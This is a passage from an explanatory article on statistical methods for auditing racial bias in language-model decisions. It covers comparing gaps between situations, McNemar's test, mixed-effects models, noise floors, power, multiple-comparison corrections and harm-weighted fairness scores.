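The names must also signal the intended race. When Tamkin and colleagues asked people to guess the race behind the names in their test, people guessed right for every White name they saw but for only 58% of the Black names, which included "Jada Williams". Weak signals may partly explain why names had a smaller effect than explicit labels in that test.

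### The difference between two gaps

Suppose the model favours Black applicants by 3 points for interviews and White applicants by 1 point for loans, and each gap has a standard error of 1 point. The gaps lie on opposite sides of zero, so they differ by 3 + 1 = 4 points. The standard error of the difference combines both errors:

standard error of the difference = √(1² + 1²) = 1.41

z = 4 / 1.41 = 2.8

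The z-score is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, and a score beyond 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the two gaps were equal, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 200 tests. The average of the two gaps favours Black applicants by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.71. That is not significant, so a researcher who reported only the average would miss the difference between the gaps.

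This result shows that the gaps differ, but not that the direction reverses. The loan gap is only one standard error from zero, so the model might favour Black applicants for interviews and treat loan applicants equally. Both gaps would have to be clearly different from zero, in opposite directions, to establish a reversal.

Now suppose that both gaps favour Black applicants, by 3 points for interviews and 1 point for loans. These results do not show that the model is biased only in hiring, even though the interview gap is significant (z = 3) and the loan gap is not (z = 1). The gaps differ by 2 points, with a z-score of 2 / 1.41 = 1.4. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 16% of the time.

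The statistician Andrew Gelman describes this mistake in a blog post, *the difference* (2005). He imagines one experiment with an estimate of 25 and another with an estimate of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference of 15 has a standard error of 14.1. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), he points out that even p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 need not reflect a real difference between two identical experiments. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no true effect.)

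Direct tests of a difference need large samples, as in medical trials that compare a drug's effect in younger and older patients. Researchers sometimes accept p-values up to 0.10 for such tests, which they should agree in advance (*Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*). A non-significant result can give a false sense of consistency, according to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*.

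The formula above assumes that the errors in the two gaps are independent. Using the same names in both situations can break that assumption, but it can also make the estimate of the difference more precise. If one Black name does badly in both situations, it lowers both gaps, and its effect cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the other. To take advantage of this, the researcher can calculate the difference for each pair of names and measure how much those differences vary.

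### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks for a gap in one situation when the outcome is yes or no. It uses only the split pairs, in which the two copies of a case get different answers. If b is the number of pairs where only the Black-named copy succeeds and c the number where only the White-named copy does, then:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the name made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to favour either group. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 15 pairs favouring the Black name and 45 favouring the White name, the formula gives 30² / 60 = 15, which is strong evidence of bias. With 28 and 32, it gives 4² / 60 = 0.27, which is not significant.

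The formula is an approximation that works badly with few split pairs. The exact test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. If five pairs split and all favour the White name, the p-value is 6.25%, the chance that five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. This is just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too cautious and prefer a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 3.1% for the same five pairs.

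Neither version tests whether bias differs between situations. A researcher who runs McNemar's test separately on interviews and loans, then compares whether each result is significant, repeats the mistake that Gelman describes.

### Many situations at once

Comparing every pair of situations soon becomes impractical, since 70 situations make 2,415 pairs. Tamkin and colleagues instead fitted a mixed-effects model to their 70 decision scenarios. This type of regression estimates both an average effect of race and how far each scenario departs from it. They presented each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts in total.

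For each prompt they recorded p, the probability of "yes" as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and converted it to log odds:

y = ln(p / (1 − p))

Leaving out age, gender and the other racial groups, the model for scenario j is:

y = (β₀ + aⱼ) + (β₁ + bⱼ) × Black + error

- Black is 1 for a Black person and 0 for a White person.
- β₀ + aⱼ sets how likely a "yes" is for a White person in scenario j.
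- β₁ is the average effect of race over all the scenarios.
- bⱼ is the amount by which the effect of race in scenario j differs from that average.

Suppose β₁ is 0.3. If b is 0.2 for a job offer, the effect of race is 0.5 in favour of Black people, so a Black person's chance of a "yes" would be 62% where a White person's is 50%. If b is −0.5 for parole, the effect is 0.2 in favour of White people, and a Black person's chance would be 45% where a White person's is 50%. Such a model also pulls the noisiest scenario estimates towards the average, which reduces the influence of chance results but can hide a scenario where the bias really is different.

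When prompts stated race, Claude 2.0 favoured Black people in almost every scenario, though the size of the effect varied. Emotional wording made the effect larger and a formal bulleted list made it smaller. Most kinds of decision had only one scenario, so a difference between the parole and job scenarios might come from the details of the two invented people rather than the kind of decision.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested whether instructions reduced the bias. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or to ignore demographic details, reduced the average effect of race, gender and age to about 0.15. The new decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92. The correlation matters because a model that gave everyone the same answer would have no gap but would be useless. Karvonen and Marks later found that instructions did not prevent bias in more realistic hiring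 prompts.

### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Whether two gaps differ in size can depend on the scale used to measure them. A gap of 0.5 in log odds is about 12 percentage points if the lower probability is 50%, but only about 2 if it is 95%.

White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, give an example from a trial of ultrasound scans for babies with suspected hip problems. Scans cut the share of babies who received treatment from 97% to 68% when doctors' suspicion was strong, and from 32% to 28% when it was moderate. These reductions of 28 and 4 percentage points (after rounding) differ significantly, but the corresponding ratios, 0.71 and 0.86, do not.

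Changing the scale cannot change which group a bias favours, because groups with equal rates have no gap on any scale. Claims that a bias is larger in one situation than another therefore need more care than claims that it favours different groups in different situations. White and Elbourne recommend choosing the scale before analysing the data. Percentage points are usually the clearest choice for decisions about people, since they translate directly into numbers of jobs or loans.

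### Averages with and without direction

An average can keep the direction of each gap, so that opposite gaps cancel, or it can use only their sizes.

| Gaps in two situations | Average with direction | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Favours Black people by 3 points, White people by 1 | Favours Black people by 1 point | 2 points |
| Favours Black people by 2 points, White people by 2 | No gap | 2 points |
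| Favours Black people by 2 points in both | Favours Black people by 2 points | 2 points |

The average with direction shows which group is favoured overall. The average size shows how much race typically matters, but it is the same in all three rows, so it cannot show whether the direction changes.

Chance also inflates the average size, as it may have done with the awards in Lukk's study. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several common measures of differences between groups have this fault. For the variance, the inflation has a simple form:

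expected variance of the estimates = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects the estimate. In the example with opposite gaps of 3 points and 1 point, the variance is 8 and the average squared standard error is 1, which leaves 7, or a standard deviation of 2.6 points between situations. If both gaps favour the same group, the variance is 2 and subtracting 1 leaves 1, or a standard deviation of 1 point. Two situations are too few for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation works for 70.

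Researchers often estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their data, which adds more noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract that noise too. When they applied their method to a standard income data set, some differences between groups in a model's performance that had seemed significant no longer were.

### Noise floors

Another common measure is the flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the person's race changes. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses it alongside the average absolute difference in scores, since a score can change without changing the decision. Neither measure shows which group the model favours, and both rise when a model gives inconsistent answers.

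The noise floor is the rate at which answers change when the prompt stays the same. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it for models that worked through invented hospital cases in several steps, from triage to prescribing. The researchers ran 16 cases ten times each and compared every pair of runs. For the main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answers differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rates ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

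The high rate for controlled drugs may come partly from the question, because the researchers gave the model no criteria for when caution was appropriate. An auditor who finds a high noise floor should check whether the question is clear before attributing the noise to the model.

If a model answers "yes" with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If the probability is p for a White patient and q for an otherwise identical Black patient, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

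expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (q − p)²

Suppose p is 50% and q is 60%. The noise floors are then 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the expected flip rate is 50%. The 10-point racial gap has therefore raised the flip rate by only 1 point. If the auditor had measured the noise floor for White patients alone, it would have equalled the flip rate, and the comparison would have shown no bias. A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is therefore not evidence of equal treatment. The ordinary racial gap is a better measure because it would show all 10 points.

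Comparing results with the noise floor can also prevent false alarms. In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, 6 of 24 decisions changed when the researchers changed the patient's description to a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, but 5 of 24 changed when the description stayed the same. This check had a flaw, because the researchers had reworded one of the prompts for the reference patient.

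Several methods can reduce the noise. Turning off randomness removed the noise in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model on a company's servers still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers lowered the main model's noise floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. Young and Matthews gave both patients in a pair the same random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices, but this helped in only about half of the configurations that accepted a seed.

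The first two methods also change the system being tested. With randomness off, a model always gives its more likely answer. A shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% would then change every decision, while a shift from 60% to 90% would change none. If a hospital uses single answers at ordinary settings, the auditor should test those.

### What a null result rules out

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that a test would probably find. By the usual standard of an 80% chance of a significant result, it is:

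minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to put four-fifths of estimates beyond that threshold. A gap with a standard error of 1 point must be at least 2.8 points for the test to detect it reliably. A difference between two such gaps must be at least 4 points, the size of the difference in the interview and loan example. With 1,000 pairs per situation, 60 of which split, the minimum detectable difference is about 3 points. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 9,300 pairs per situation.

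Researchers who test many groups or situations use stricter limits for significance. The Holm correction keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction aims to keep the expected share of false findings among all the findings below 5%. Both start by sorting the p-values, as in this invented example with five comparisons:

| p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
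|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.018 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Under Holm's method, the researcher goes down the list and stops at the first p-value above its limit, which leaves two findings. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the researcher keeps every finding down to the last p-value below its limit, which leaves four. The result also depends on which comparisons the researcher corrects together, which is why the six significant differences in the pain audit disappeared when Young and Matthews corrected all their comparisons at once.

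An equivalence test can provide positive evidence that a difference is small. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit in both directions. If the gaps in two situations differ by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 1 point, the interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1 points. The test would then show that the difference is smaller than 3 points, but not that it is smaller than 2.

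The choice of limit needs its own justification. Vohra and Ravikiran used the sizes of the gaps that Lukk had found, which is sensible for checking whether his results generalise. For hiring ratings, their data allowed gaps of up to 0.084 points, so they only just ruled out a gap as large as his 0.090. This does not mean that a gap of 0.084 is harmless. Their direct test of whether the gap differed between ratings and rankings was too imprecise to rule out a reversal as large as the one Lukk reported.

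A planted difference checks whether the analysis can find a bias that is known to exist. Vohra and Ravikiran added racial differences of four sizes to their emergency rankings and tried to recover them:

| Difference planted | Difference recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

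The estimates were close to the planted sizes, but only the two largest could be distinguished from zero. A researcher comparing situations could plant a 3-point gap in one and an opposite 1-point gap in the other, then check that the analysis finds a difference of 4 points. This tests the statistical analysis, but it cannot show whether the prompts bring out a bias the model has in ordinary use.

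### Weighting gaps by harm

A company choosing between models may want one score for all situations, but a plain average counts a biased film recommendation as heavily as a biased diagnosis. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, give more weight to the more harmful biases. They tested eight models on twelve data sets from nine domains:

| Weight | Domains |
|---|---|
| 3 | Medicine, law, recruitment, mental health |
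| 2 | Education, recommendations, translation |
| 1 | News summaries, general chatbots |

Each data set gives a fairness score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and the overall score is:

HALF score = 100 × sum of (weight × fairness score) / sum of weights

Claude 4 came first with 60.7. Mekky and colleagues report that weighting changed the ranking substantially and that GPT-4.1 lost second place. However, their unweighted scores do not match the plain averages of the listed scores. The paper gives Claude 4 an unweighted score of 76.3, but its twelve fairness scores average 60.9. If plain averages are used as the unweighted scores, GPT-4.1 is fifth with or without weighting, and weighting only swaps two pairs of models with adjacent ranks.

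The main objection to such scores is that the weights are value judgements. No experiment can show that bias in recruitment is exactly three times as bad as bias in a news summary. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are subjective, and note that medical translation would belong in the most serious one. The result also depends on how many data sets each field has. Medicine and mental health have two each, so each field counts twice as much as law or recruitment.

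The choice of weights can change which group an average favours. In the example where the model favours Black applicants by 3 points for interviews and White applicants by 1 point for loans, equal weights give an average of 1 point in favour of Black applicants. If loans count three times as much as interviews, the average is (3 − 3) / 4 = 0. If they count five times as much, it is (3 − 5) / 6, or a third of a point in favour of White applicants.

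Equal weights are also a value judgement, because they treat a lost interview as being as bad as a refused loan. Publishing the separate gaps lets readers apply their own weights. Readers can't do this for race with a HALF score, because it combines several kinds of bias and doesn't show which group each one favours.

### From matched tests to deployed systems

A matched test measures how a model responds to a racial cue in the prompts the researcher chose. In real use, the same model may work with long records, search results, safety filters and staff who can overrule it. Tamkin and colleagues tested only paragraph-long descriptions, and Bellibatlu and colleagues tested models without the checks a hospital would normally add.

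Researchers can test some of these additions separately. Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit hiring decisions through a software function, as an automated system might, instead of writing them as text. The gap favoured Black applicants by 1.5 points, with an interval from 1.2 points in favour of White applicants to 4.2 points in favour of Black applicants. This rules out a large effect but not a small one.

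A test also doesn't show how often each situation arises. Suppose a company uses the model from the earlier example for 1,000 Black job applicants and 100,000 Black loan applicants. If the gaps hold in practice, the job applicants get 30 more interviews than they would at the White rate, and the loan applicants get 1,000 fewer loans. An audit that weighted both situations equally would suggest the model favours Black people overall.

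Developers can also update a model on their servers without changing its name. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise auditors to measure the noise floor again whenever the model may have changed. The racial gaps should be measured again then too.
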